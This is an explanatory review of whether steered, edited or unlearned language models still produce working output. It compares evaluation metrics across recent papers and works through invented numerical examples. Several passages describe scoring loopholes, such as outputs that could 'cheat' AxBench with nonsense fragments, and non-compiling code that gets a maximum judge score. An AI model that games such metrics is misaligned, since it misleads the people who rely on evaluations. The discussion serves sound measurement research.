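# Do Steered, Edited and Unlearned Language Models Still Produce Work That Functions?

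## Background: three ways to change a model, and what it means for its output to work

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its weights are billions of numbers, learned during training, that determine how it responds to any input. The model passes each token of a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The model then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

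Training a model again from scratch is expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to change one thing about a finished model. They may want to make it refuse dangerous requests, correct an outdated fact or remove a copyrighted text it has memorized. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind to the activations, the weights, the prompt or the decoding (the rule for picking the next token). Activation steering, model editing and unlearning are three large families of interventions. Any of them can make the intended change but leave the model worse at the task it is used for. For example, a coding model may start using its developers' preferred library in every program, but the programs may crash.

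### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a model's activations while it generates. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives the recipe in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that captures the concept's direction in the space of activations, and add that vector at chosen layers during generation. If h is the activation at one of those layers and v the steering vector, the new activation is

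h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, sets how far the activation moves. The weights stay as they were, so dropping the addition restores the original model.

The most common way to find v is to subtract two averages. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with the concept "code safety". One runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer. The average over the safe prompts is μ₊, the average over the malicious ones is μ₋, and

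v = μ₊ − μ₋

Features that the two sets share mostly cancel out, but any systematic difference between them stays in v, even if unintended. For example, if the safe prompts happen to be shorter, v also partly represents prompt length.

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used this construction to push coding models toward one of two competing libraries, such as Seaborn over Matplotlib for drawing charts. They computed a vector for every layer, tried each on validation prompts, and kept the layer that turned the most outputs toward the target, regardless of whether the code ran. When they raised α from 1 to 4.5 on the charting task, more programs used the target library, but past a moderate strength the output became repetitive or incomplete.

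The same α can make a small change in one place and a large one in another, because the length of h varies a lot across layers and models. An addition of length 10 is a fifth of an activation of length 50 but a fiftieth of one of length 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the addition to the activation, using h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. With this formula, an α of 0.2 adds a fifth of the activation's length at every layer. The α of 4.5 in the library experiments multiplies an unscaled v, so the two values can't be compared directly.

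Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how much damage to expect as α grows, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They measured damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Near α = 0, cross-entropy rises in proportion to α², so halving a small α cuts the damage to about a quarter. In a full transformer (the architecture of current language models), a huge α outweighs the prompt so completely that the output no longer depends on what the user asked. When they tested real models on a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in the same way around zero and leveled off at large α. They conclude that steering always hurts global performance, which holds for an average over ordinary text. A particular program can still go from failing to passing, and a small rise in cross-entropy doesn't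 show how many programs broke.

### Model editing and unlearning

Model editing changes a model's weights to change a chosen fact or association. In the standard example, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a model that places the Space Needle in Seattle should place it in Paris after the edit. The paper's method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table. A key vector k represents the subject, here the Space Needle, and multiplying W by k gives a value vector that encodes what the model recalls about it. ROME searches for a value vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer, then changes W so that k retrieves this new value, while disturbing the other stored key-value pairs as little as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*,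 write the general aim as a sum of two penalties, one for missing the new answers and one for departing from the model's old behavior on other queries. Editing papers score the first aspect as efficacy and the second as specificity.

Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen data or knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the goal as approximating, without retraining, the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the material to forget (the forget set), often alongside ordinary training on material to keep (the retain set). Other methods only suppress knowledge by training the model to answer "I don't know", though the knowledge may remain in its weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also distinguish removal from suppression.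 They require anyone claiming removal to show that the target has little remaining influence, that the model retains enough ability, and that little else has changed.

The families overlap. Some methods that Ren and colleagues classify as unlearning redirect a model's internal representations of the forgotten material toward random vectors, which is close to steering. Researchers can also permanently erase a direction from a model by rewriting its weights.

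### What counts as working output

An output is functionally correct if it does what the task required, which for code can be checked by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small checks that feed the program an input and compare the result with the expected one. One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting positions from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 must give 12. Many differently written programs can do this, so Chen and colleagues chose not to score code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. On their own samples, the similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program that passes those tests could still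 fail on inputs they don't cover.

A model that samples its output may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. They generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs and c = 4 pass. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw three of the ten, and C(6, 3) = 20 of these contain no working program, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83. With k = 1 the formula reduces to 4/10. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.78 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

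The choice of k can greatly affect how much harm an intervention appears to do. If the model passes on 8 of the 10 samples before the intervention and 4 after it, pass@1 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but pass@3 falls only from 1 to 0.83, since one success in three attempts is enough. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, uses a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed and is estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the same example, pass^3 falls from 0.47 to 0.03.

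Factual answers have no test suite, so a grader compares them with a reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer, with replies graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the grading rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a hesitant reply still counts as correct if it eventually commits to the right answer, while a reply that offers several candidates and commits to none counts as not attempted. *HalluLens* (2025) sets out two rates based on these grades, the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted. The two can move in opposite directions. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and skips 20, it scores 40% overall and 50% on attempted questions. An intervention that makes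 it more cautious might leave 30 right, 10 wrong and 60 skipped, which lowers the overall score to 30% but raises the score on attempted questions to 75%.

In multi-step tasks the model acts as an agent that calls tools, looks things up and changes records. Success depends on the final state of those records, however polite and plausible the transcript is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this rule in *τ-bench*, where an agent that has to change a customer's flight succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar check to business workflows. An agent fails if it makes the required change but also wrongly alters something else, or if the run ends in a system error.

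### Hitting the target and still working: an invented example

The following example is invented, but its setting comes from Rahman and colleagues' library experiments. A team has 100 coding tasks, each with its own tests, and wants the programs to use a particular library. The model writes two programs for each task, one without steering and one with it.

| Programs out of 100 (invented figures) | Before steering | After steering |
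|---|---|---|
| Use the wanted library | 10 | 90 |
| Pass their tests | 70 | 40 |
| Do both | 8 | 35 |
| Use the library but fail | 2 | 55 |
| Pass without the library | 62 | 5 |
| Do neither | 28 | 5 |

The target hit rate, the share of outputs that show the intended behavior, rises from 10% to 90%, so by that measure alone the steering looks almost completely successful. The joint success rate, the share of outputs that both show the behavior and work, more than quadruples from 8% to 35%, even though the number of working programs falls from 70 to 40.

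The joint rate could rise because so few programs used the library before steering. The 62 programs that worked without it did not count toward the initial 8%. Among the programs that did use the library, the share that worked fell from 8 in 10 before steering to 35 in 90 after.

Finding out what happened to the working programs means following each task from one run to the other.

| Tasks (invented figures) | Pass after steering | Fail after steering | Total |
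|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before steering | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Failed before steering | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The retention rate is the share of previously solved tasks that the model still solves, 38 of 70, or 54%. The breakage rate is the share of those tasks that it no longer solves, 32 of 70, or 46%. The repair rate is the share of previously failed tasks that the model now solves, 2 of 30, or 7%. Neither the hit rate nor the joint success rate reflects the loss of 32 working programs to steering. The overall pass rate reflects only the net change, 70 − 32 + 2 = 40. An intervention that broke 20 programs and repaired 20 others would leave the pass rate at 70%, with a retention rate of 71%.

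The most important figure depends on what the team wanted. If it can only ship code that uses the library, the change helped, because it now has 35 usable programs instead of 8. But if the team merely preferred the library and wanted the model to stay otherwise the same, it has lost almost half of its working code.

Measuring the hit rate and pass rate separately does not determine the joint rate. Among 100 programs with 90 hits and 40 passes, the overlap could be anywhere from 30 to 40 programs; with 60 hits and 50 passes, it could be anywhere from 10 to 50. Finding the joint rate requires checking both properties on each program. *World of Workflows* (2026) reports an equivalent measure for agents alongside the plain success rate: the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any constraint.

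The gap between the two rates can be wider in real experiments than in the invented example. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied the role a variable plays in a program, such as accumulating a running total. They removed directions associated with such roles from three models in Google's Gemma family by changing the weights so that the layers could no longer write along those directions. The intended result was a program without the role. The role disappeared in 41 of 91 cases in the smallest model, 72 of 109 in the middle one and 131 of 187 in the largest, but only 2, 4 and 15 of those programs also passed their tests. The hit rates were therefore 45% to 70%, while the joint success rates were only 2% to 8%. The retention rate can't be calculated from these counts because it also depends on how many programs passed before the removal.

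Repair is measured on tasks the model failed before it was changed, and breakage on tasks it had solved. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, steered models that fill in the data type of a variable. They tested only on prompts they had altered until the model answered wrongly, so accuracy before steering was zero. Steering raised it to between 20% and 90%, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. These are repair rates, and the test could not measure breakage because the model had answered none of the prompts correctly. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both repair, which they call "correction" (4.04% of failing programs), and breakage, which they call "corruption" (14.66% of working ones).

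Apparent breakage can also be due to chance. A model that solves a task on 80% of its attempts will fail one rerun in five without any intervention, so a breakage rate from sampled programs needs to be compared with a second unsteered run, in addition to the usual statistical tests. Tahimic and Cheng avoided the problem by generating at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token.

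## What steering, editing and unlearning papers report as success

Some steering papers check only whether an output has the intended property. Many others add a quality score from an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs), which rates fluency or relevance without testing whether the output works. Editing and unlearning papers measure success differently, but some of their measures can also give a perfect score to output that doesn't work.

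### Steering code toward a language or library

Rahman and colleagues counted only hits in their experiments, which supplied the setting for the invented example. They steered three models, CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B, between five pairs: PyTorch and TensorFlow, NumPy and CuPy, Matplotlib and Seaborn, C++'s standard library and Boost, and the languages Python and C++. For each of the four library pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts that asked for the target, 100 that asked for the other library and 100 that mentioned neither. For Python and C++, the researchers took 162 problems from MultiPL-E, a multilingual version of standard coding benchmarks, and removed anything that revealed the language. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half for testing.

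A separate model, Qwen3-32B, labeled each output yes or no for whether it matched the target. Without steering, the models mostly wrote Python and NumPy and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. With steering, CodeGemma often switched almost completely to whichever alternative the researchers chose. Steering often overrode the prompt even when it explicitly asked for the competing language or library, though less reliably for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy.

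The paper does not report running the generated programs, which affects the choice of layer as well as the final score. Suppose that on 50 validation prompts, one layer gives 45 hits, of which 10 work, and another gives 42 hits, of which 35 work. Researchers choosing by hits alone would keep the first layer. The same problem affects the choice of steering strength, because strong steering produced incomplete programs, and an incomplete program can still be labeled "yes" if it imports Seaborn. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their label "does not fully measure code correctness or quality". MultiPL-E's unit tests could have provided better evidence for Python and C++, but the researchers would have had to adapt the tests first, because the tests call each function by name and the researchers had removed the function signatures.

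Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, steered models toward C++ for scientific programming. They wrote 84 tasks, such as solving the matrix equation Ax = b by Gauss-Seidel iteration, and sampled 25 answers to each. One of their methods raises the activation of a single neuron in Llama-3.2-3B. Before the change, C++ never made up more than 10% of the answers to any task; afterward, its share often approached 100%. Their other method uses small classifiers (probes) to choose a steering vector at each layer. Its main result is a rise in the probes' average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.56. Accuracy here is how often a probe assigns a prompt to the right group of steering vectors, so it doesn't show whether the resulting program is in C++, let alone whether it works.

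Sharma and Raman write that a full validation of the code was beyond the scope of their study, but they suggest that steering a neuron can change the programming language while maintaining functional correctness. Their own sample doesn't support this. The steered C++ program for Gauss-Seidel, as printed, would not compile, because it uses the variable `sum` outside the loop that declares it. Even with that fixed, the function would discard its solution, because it returns nothing. The unsteered Python program beside it is also wrong, because it never reads the entries of A above the diagonal and so can't solve the general problem. Since there was no working program to start with, the sample can't show whether steering maintains correctness or breaks it.

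### AxBench's score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a steering benchmark that covers far more targets. For each model layer it has 500 concepts, such as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The model answers ordinary user instructions while a steering method pushes it toward the concept. An LLM judge then gives the answer three separate scores, each 0, 1 or 2:

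- the concept score c, for how well the answer incorporates the concept
- the instruct score i, for how closely the answer relates to the instruction
- the fluency score f, for how natural the text is

The overall score is their harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give 2, and scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. An answer that is all concept and ignores the instruction scores 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

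This scoring improves on counting hits. Wu and colleagues added the fluency score because a model could otherwise "cheat" with fragments that mention both the concept and the topic but make no sense. For each method, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength with the best overall score from 14 options, and five other instructions to evaluate it. In every method they tested, stronger steering lowered the instruct score.

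But none of the three scores asks whether the answer is right. The judge's instructions for the instruct score tell it to consider only the topic, regardless of grammar, coherence or informativeness. Those for fluency tell it to disregard completeness and relevance. Suppose the concept is C++ syntax, which is close to one of the benchmark's actual concepts, and the instruction asks for a function that averages a list of prices. The steered model writes:

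```cpp
double average(const std::vector<double>& prices) {
    double total = 0.0;
    for (double price : prices) {
        total += price;
    }
    return sum / prices.size();
}
```

The program won't compile because its last line uses `sum`, which doesn't exist, instead of `total`. Under the judge's instructions it still deserves 2 for concept, since it is all C++, 2 for relating to the instruction and 2 for reading smoothly. Its overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (½ + ½ + ½) = 2, which is the maximum. A working Python function would get 0 for concept and therefore 0 overall. A careful judge might deduct a point for the undeclared variable, but the instructions don't require it to check for one.

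A sample from Wu and colleagues' paper shows the same weakness in prose. Asked to explain natural selection while steered toward positive sentiments, a Gemma model called it "a resounding success" and praised its participants and attendees, as if natural selection were a conference. The judge gave this 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. That is higher than the 1.075 average for prompting, the best method on that model and layer.

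*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) still uses the AxBench score, here to defend sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. Wu and colleagues had found that sparse autoencoders steered poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labeled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, although AxBench scores give little information about how many of the answers were correct.

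### Trait scores at a fixed level of coherence

Studies that steer a model's personality usually report a trait score and a coherence score for the same answers. The trait score alone can mislead. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had GPT-4.1 score answers for 50 behaviors from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering Llama 3.1 8B gave an average trait score of 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for the same model when prompted. But across all behaviors and trials, relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 under prompting.

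A method can get a higher trait score just because its developers applied it more strongly, which usually makes the output less coherent. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore compare trait scores at the same coherence. They search for steering strengths that bring average coherence close to a chosen level, such as 80 out of 100, and interpolate between the nearest results above and below it. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 70, and a slightly higher strength gives a coherence of 76 and a trait score of 90, the reported trait score at coherence 80 is 80.

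The coherence level at which methods are compared can decide which one scores higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, a standard steering vector (the difference between two averages) scored 74.8 for the target traits at coherence 80, while prompting scored 71.6 at a higher coherence. When Heyman and Vandeputte held the vector to the coherence that prompting had reached, the vector's trait score fell to 34.8. Their own best method still scored 83.9 under this stricter comparison, so its advantage over prompting did not come only from accepting less coherent text.

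A model that writes 80 perfect answers and 20 useless ones could still have an average coherence of 80. Coherent answers can also be false. One of the three traits in the evaluation is "hallucinating", where a successful answer is invented but can read perfectly well. A combined score can also hide a loss. In the same paper, the best new method scored 0.871 on AxBench's smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting, because better concept scores more than made up for answers that were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

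A script can replace the judge for some targets. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, steered models to obey constraints such as "answer in JSON" or "use only lowercase letters". A script from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, checked whether the output complied. When the prompt didn't state the constraint, steering raised compliance with the format instructions from about 10% to about 30%. To measure response quality, the researchers had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each request, such as whether an essay on a presidency gives the political context, and then answer them for the model's response. This is closer to a test of function than fluency is, because the questions depend on the task, but the answers still depend on GPT-4o's reading.

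Two benchmarks use more demanding tests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) requires control, preserved abilities and robustness at one fixed setting. Researchers therefore can't demonstrate control at a strong setting and preserved abilities at a weaker one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures a broad range of side effects and finds no activation-steering method that dominates prompting.

### What editing and unlearning papers count

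Editing papers usually compare the edited model's output with a reference. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, edited coding models that still recommended outdated library functions, such as `torch.svd()` where current code should call `torch.linalg.svd()`. They kept only prompts on which a model gave the outdated call in all three attempts, so its success rate before editing was zero. They counted an edit as effective if the model then completed the prompt with the new call. They repeated this check on reworded prompts and on different code that needs the same call. They also measured specificity, which is whether completions for unrelated code stayed the same, even if those completions were wrong. None of these four checks requires the surrounding program to run. An earlier study, *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024), used similar measures and added a fluency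 score based on 64 tokens that the edited model generated freely.

Even for short factual answers, the use of a reference answer can make the model look better than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a common procedure called teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, and the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it. Suppose an edit should teach a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Even if the model would have begun with "Pablo", it is given "Horacio" before it predicts the surname. If it then predicts "Coppola", it gets partial credit for an answer it would never have given.

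Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such conventions affect reported success. They edited three models to correct answers the models had previously got wrong, so the success rate is the share of those errors that the edits fixed. Success averaged 95.6% under the usual test, which also cuts the output to the length of the expected answer. It averaged 38.9% when the models generated answers freely and an LLM judge graded them. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the success rate of one method, GRACE, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. They attribute the drop mainly to models giving the right answer and then adding false information, which the usual test had cut off.

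Counting working programs alone can also mislead, because a program may pass its tests without using the edited knowledge. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited coding models to use altered versions of Python functions, such as `create_tuple` in place of `tuple`. They ran the generated programs in an environment where only the altered version existed. They counted a successful adoption if a program passed its tests and used the new function correctly, so this count is a joint measure of success. If the passing programs all avoided the function, they counted a workaround.

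Unlearning papers commonly measure both what a model forgets and what it retains. Ren and colleagues call these unlearning effectiveness and model utility, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also calls for metrics that capture both. Papers usually measure the two with different prompts, because the goal is for the model to fail on questions about the forgotten material. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared toolkit for comparing methods, therefore tests utility on general tasks and on data outside the forget set. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the comparison to models that handle images as well as text, and adds tests of robustness to attacks.

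### Thirteen papers side by side

The table below is a selective list that favors work on code, benchmarks that compare many methods, and papers from 2025 and 2026. It leaves out steering studies that run the resulting programs, such as Vasson and colleagues' work on variable roles, so it can't show how common such tests are. "Partly" means the paper measures something related to function, such as fluency. The last column is about running the output itself, so a script that only inspects the text doesn't count.

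| Paper | Field | Target measure | Scored by | Function measured? | On the same outputs? | Output executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Steering | Program uses the target language or library | LLM judge | No | – | No |
| Sharma and Raman | Steering | Share of C++ answers; probe accuracy | Language of the code; known groups of prompts | No | – | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering | Concept appears in the answer | LLM judge | Partly: relevance, fluency | Yes | No |
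| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering | AxBench score | LLM judge | Partly: relevance, fluency | Yes | No |
| Bas and Novak | Steering | Answer shows the trait | LLM judge | Partly: relevance, coherence | Yes | No |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Steering | Trait score at fixed coherence | LLM judge | Partly: coherence | Yes | No |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Steering | Answer obeys a constraint | Script | Partly: questions about quality | Yes | No |
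| *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* | Editing | Model gives the edited answer | Comparison with a reference | Partly: fluency | No, separate generation | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Editing | Model gives the new library call | Comparison with a reference | Partly: unrelated code unchanged | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Editing | Model answers the edited question correctly | LLM judge | Yes: correctness is the target | Yes | No |
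| Chhetri and colleagues | Editing | Program uses the altered function | Interface check | Yes: unit tests | Yes | Yes |
| *OpenUnlearning* | Unlearning | Influence of the forget set is gone | Several metrics | Yes: general tasks, other data | No | No |
| *Open-MMUnlearning* | Unlearning | Target knowledge is gone | Several metrics | Yes: retained utility | No | No |

Five of the seven steering papers check the same output for both the target and some form of quality. Their quality measures are weak, since an answer can be coherent and relevant but still wrong. The two unlearning papers test real abilities, but not on the prompts they use to measure unlearning.

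### Why researchers use these measures

Many targets, such as sycophancy and cheerfulness, have no test that a computer can run, so someone has to read the answers. An LLM judge can do this cheaply for thousands of answers. This explains why a judge scores the target, but not why a judge should also score the function when the task has its own test, since unit tests can still be run on a cheerful program.

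Comparing one line of code with a reference can also take much less work than running the code. Lin and colleagues drew their prompts from 65,596 functions on GitHub, and running a completed function would often require the rest of its project and the right versions of its libraries.

Researchers also use steering to test causal hypotheses about how a model works, and these tests don't require the output to function. Wu and colleagues describe steering evaluation as a measure of causal efficacy. If adding a vector makes a model write Seaborn code, the vector influences the choice of library, even if the programs don't run. Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether their vectors had this kind of influence, which hit rates can largely establish. Hit rates are weaker evidence at high steering strengths, where the output starts to repeat itself and a hit may only show that the vector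 makes the word "seaborn" more likely.

But Rahman and colleagues also present steering as a lightweight alternative to prompting or fine-tuning for controlling what a model generates. Hit rates alone can't support that claim, because a developer who asks for Seaborn also wants the program to draw the chart.

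## Ability tests run on separate prompts

Many researchers check whether a change has damaged a model by testing it on unrelated questions. They might steer a model toward cheerfulness and, with the steering still on, have it answer questions about chemistry and law. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. This is a separate-prompt test because it measures ability on different prompts from those used to measure the target behavior, in this case cheerfulness. Its main advantage over a fluency score is that answers can be checked against a key. If accuracy stays about the same across thousands of unrelated questions, the steering probably hasn't caused broad damage.

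### SteerScope: 23 methods and eleven side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces a test suite called SteerScope and makes a very broad comparison of this kind. The researchers ran 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024. Nineteen intervene on activations, and the other four are baselines: two kinds of prompting, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. The methods target AxBench's 500 concepts, and the researchers tried most activation methods at 14 steering strengths.

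SteerScope has 15 metrics. Concept expression is AxBench's concept score, from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results vary with the choice of examples. The remaining eleven measure side effects:

| Side effect | What the model produces | Scoring | Same outputs as the target score? |
|---|---|---|---|
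| Relevance to the instruction | Up to 128 tokens | LLM judge | Yes |
| Fluency | Up to 128 tokens | LLM judge | Yes |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | Probabilities for the listed answers | Answer key | No |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Probabilities for two answers | Answer key | No |
| Social bias (BBQ, two metrics) | Probabilities for the listed answers | Bias formula | No |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Probabilities for the listed answers | Answer key | No |
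| Mathematics (MATH, easiest level only) | Up to 1,024 tokens | Exact final answer | No |
| Obeying constraints (IFEval) | Up to 1,024 tokens | Script | No |
| Harmful answers and needless refusals (JailbreakBench, two metrics) | Up to 150 tokens | LLM judge | No |

None of the 15 metrics tests code by running it, even though some of the 500 concepts concern code. The closest are MATH, which is scored against exact answers, and IFEval, which is scored by a script.

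The researchers combine the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and taking the unweighted average. A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 counts as 0.1, and so does a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50%. Improvements count as negative losses.

Stronger steering generally raised both concept expression and the composite loss. One of the most effective methods was A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's technique that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At the strength with the best AxBench score, it raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points, with a composite loss of 0.12, meaning that the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their range. On the 2B model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11.

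On both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, including A-PSR, also had larger side effects. A developer who needs a very strong effect may still choose one of these methods and accept the extra damage. The researchers cite earlier reports of similar trade-offs, including *Mind the Performance Gap* by Sprejer and colleagues (2026).

The result could depend on weighting all eleven metrics equally, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They counted prompting as beaten if any other method had higher concept expression and a lower composite loss. Prompting stayed unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models when the weights were drawn evenly from all possible combinations. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it stayed unbeaten in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger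 one. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might find a steering method that suits them better than prompting.

The two AxBench-style quality scores seem to understate A-PSR's damage. In a test on 50 text concepts with the 9B model, relevance fell by 0.20 points (10% of its 2-point range) and fluency by 0.10 (5%). If those losses are typical of all 500 concepts, the other nine metrics must have lost about 13% on average to produce a composite of 0.12.

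In the same test, the standard difference-of-averages vector raised concept expression by only 0.46 points, compared with 1.41 for A-PSR, and reduced relevance almost twice as much as A-PSR did.

Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the steering direction on the 2B model eliminated the MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular directions, not from small disturbances in general.

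### Larger side effects in other languages

For 50 text concepts, the researchers also gave the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often occurred in the other languages too, but answer quality suffered. Of the 13 methods with a substantial effect on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

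HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate each steering vector, did more damage in other languages than in English. It increased concept expression by 0.79 points in English and 0.80 in the other languages. But it reduced relevance by 0.34 points in English and 0.72 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.16 and 0.45. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of the damage in the other languages. Prompting also reduced relevance, but only by 0.11 points in English and 0.20 elsewhere.

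*FaithSteer-BENCH* also tests robustness to changing conditions, but only at its one fixed setting per method. This suits a developer who has already chosen a setting and wants to know whether it will keep working when conditions change. SteerScope's sweeps are more useful for choosing a setting, because they show what the model loses with each increase in control. SteerScope also covers side effects on language quality and safety, which *FaithSteer-BENCH* leaves out.

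### Why MMLU results disagree

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how steering affects general ability. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models toward and away from three behaviors. They describe the changes in accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, as typically below 5%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found that one way of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty cut its MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%.

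Li and colleagues' results vary more than their summary suggests. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, the largest change was below 5 points. But Llama 7B lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points on MMLU in every steered setting, and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3. Without steering, Qwen 7B scored 46.1%, about 20 points below the 3B model from the same family. The test may have failed to register many of the model's correct answers, perhaps because of their format, so the gain may not mean that steering added knowledge.

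Some of the unchanged scores are weak evidence that steering did no damage. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU with and without steering. Random guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the model showed almost no ability that steering could have damaged. The four Qwen models' TriviaQA scores changed by less than a tenth of a point in every steered setting. That is odd for Qwen 7B, because the same vectors changed its MMLU score by up to 12 points.

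The choice of tokens to steer might explain some of this. In one place the paper describes steering the tokens of the prompt, and in another the tokens after it. A model computes the first token of its answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, so steering that starts after the prompt can't change a one-letter answer, even if it would damage a longer one.

Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those of the exam question. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, which gave them a direction v̂ and a boundary m. Each token has a position ρ along that direction, and tokens with ρ below m count as dishonest. They compared three ways of using the direction at a single layer:

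- **Fixed addition (SwFC)** adds the same vector to every token.
- **Target projection (StTP)** moves every token below the boundary to one fixed position, far on the honest side.
- **Mirror projection (StMP)** adds 2α(m − ρ) along v̂ to tokens below the boundary, so tokens just below it move only a little.

The honesty and coherence scores below, both out of 100, come from conversations in which a system prompt told the model to be deceptive. The MMLU scores come from separate runs at the same strengths.

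| Method | Honesty score | Coherence | MMLU, steered toward honesty | MMLU, steered toward compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

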